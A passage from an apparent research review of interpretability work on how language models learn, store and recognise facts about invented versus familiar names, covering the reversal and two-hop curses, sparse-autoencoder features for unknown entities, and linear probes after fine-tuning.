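A well-known failure called the reversal curse shows the same unevenness. A model that learns "A is B" does not learn "B is A". Berglund and colleagues named the failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), a study that used invented celebrities. Nief and colleagues give the example of a model that has read that Werner Herzog starred in a film with Nicolas Cage, always with Herzog named first. The model fails when the sentence starts with Cage. In their own experiments, they trained one model on a single direction and another on both. The first learned the form of the sentences but not the reversed facts, so swapping weights between the two models helped to locate where those facts were stored.

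A target model that has always read the name "Gravos Brixuna" before the drink "brulvane" may have no usable link from the drink to the person. A probe can read the drink from the activations at "Gravos Brixuna" even when a method that looks for him in the activations at "brulvane" finds nothing. The drinks test covers only the link from name to drink, so the reverse link needs a separate test.

The other failure concerns two-step reasoning. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans taught models fictional facts and found that models trained on links from A to B and from B to C fail to learn the link from A to C. Feng and colleagues' success with John Doe does not contradict this, because only one of their two facts was new. The model had already learned what people speak in Tokyo, and had probably been trained on many sentences that relied on such knowledge. If the researcher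 taught her model that Gravos likes brulvane and, separately, that brulvane comes from Lumina, asking where his favourite drink comes from would be a much harder test.

The problems of reversal and two-step inference were both still unsettled in late 2026. Mehri and Schütze count both among the logical consequences of facts, and say the evidence is mixed on how well models draw such consequences.

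### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In all these experiments, models learn about people or things that are new to them. Models seem to represent whether a name is new, which could affect how they process it.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about real basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found some features active almost only on known names and others active almost only on unknown ones. The same features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories, and those in the middle layers did so best. The invented names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine" both activated the feature for unknown names.

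These features also affected behaviour. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller chat model, it refused to answer almost every question and could refuse to talk about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about a player who does not exist.

One reason seems to be that the unknown-name feature weakens the attention that normally carries attributes from the name to the end of the question. In the drinks test, if Gravos still counts as unknown after the biographies, the model may handle his drink differently from a famous person's, even if it has stored both the same way.

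#### Detecting a new name without acting on it

More recent work confirms that models' activations distinguish unfamiliar names from familiar ones, but it is less clear about whether this affects the models' answers. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, used Pythia models, whose training data anyone can search. Their invented names appeared a median of 0 to 2 times in that data, depending on the type of fact, compared with 112 to 1,989 times for the real names. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, a linear probe at the last token of the name separated the two groups with an AUC above 0.9. The models still gave specific answers about invented people, such as a particular birthplace, when a vaguer answer would have been safer.

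Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found an even sharper contrast in Gemma 2 2B. From layer 5 onward, a probe perfectly distinguished questions about invented things from questions about real ones. But the direction separating the two was almost perpendicular to the one that made the model refuse, with a cosine similarity of 0.12. Adding a separating direction calculated from the activations made the model invent answers more often.

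Galeone and colleagues also found that strengthening a sparse-autoencoder feature for unfamiliar names did not change how often the model refused, whereas Ferrando and colleagues could reliably make the same model refuse. The two studies may have changed different things. Galeone and colleagues used a feature from layer 22 of 26, by which point attention may already have carried the attributes away from the name. Ferrando and colleagues chose features that generalised well across kinds of name, and changed them both at the name and at the end of the prompt. Even if unfamiliar names can be detected perfectly from the activations, this does not show that the model treats them differently.

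#### Whether teaching changes the signal

The best evidence that it does comes from *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025). The researchers replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random strings, split the people into six groups, and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about one group after another. After each stage, they averaged the activations for each group.

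The averages lay along a line from names the model had never seen, through names from earlier stages, to names it had just learned. Whenever the researchers trained the model on another group, that group moved to the "just learned" end. A direction calculated only to separate seen from unseen names also put the groups in the right order. The researchers suggest this may be the same signal Ferrando and colleagues found, though they did not test whether it affects refusals.

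So teaching a model about Gravos probably makes it represent his name as more familiar. But fine-tuning can also blur the distinction between what a model knows and what it doesn't. In *SEAT* (2025), the model initially represented known and unknown questions differently. After full fine-tuning on one set of invented facts, its activations for the newly learned facts were indistinguishable from those for questions it could not answer. It also tended to answer confidently where it would previously have responded "I don't know".

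The researcher can check which of these has happened in her own model. She makes up another 200 names in the same way, leaves them out of the biographies, and trains a probe to separate real names that are known to the model from those that aren't. If the probe classifies the taught names as known and the extra ones as unknown, the taught names resemble known real names in at least this respect.

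Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found that a linear probe could distinguish names learned in the first stage of training from those learned in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names it had not been trained on. If the biographies of all the brulvane drinkers came early in training and those of another group came late, a drinks probe could therefore separate the groups by when their names were learned instead of by drink. Mixing all the biographies from the start prevents this, and when the researchers did so, their probes scored 50%, the same as guessing.

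### Whether real facts are stored in the same way

Nief and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar names. One dataset used invented films and actors, another used invented films and real actors, and a third used real films and actors with the casts shuffled. The results were similar enough to surprise the researchers. At least after fine-tuning, models seem to retrieve new facts in the same places whether or not the names were already familiar.

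The facts a model learned in its original training differ from the table of drinks because real attributes are not arbitrary, and no choice of names can fix this. Someone's name, birthplace, language and employer tend to go together, so a model can store less by keeping the pattern and a few exceptions. With an arbitrary table, it has to store each person separately. Mehri and Schütze also found large differences in how well a linear probe could read different relations among real facts, so there may be no single way of storing real facts for the invented ones to match.

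In the closest thing to a direct test, Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, each with five rewritten versions. They again switched on the new weights at selected tokens. Doing this at both the first actor's name and the last token still restored nearly all of the performance, but doing it at either one alone restored less than it had with the invented films. Twenty articles is a small sample, and the model may already have known about some of the films. Although the facts were real, the model still learned them by fine-tuning, so the experiment is better evidence of how models learn new facts than of how they stored facts from pretraining, such as the capital of France.
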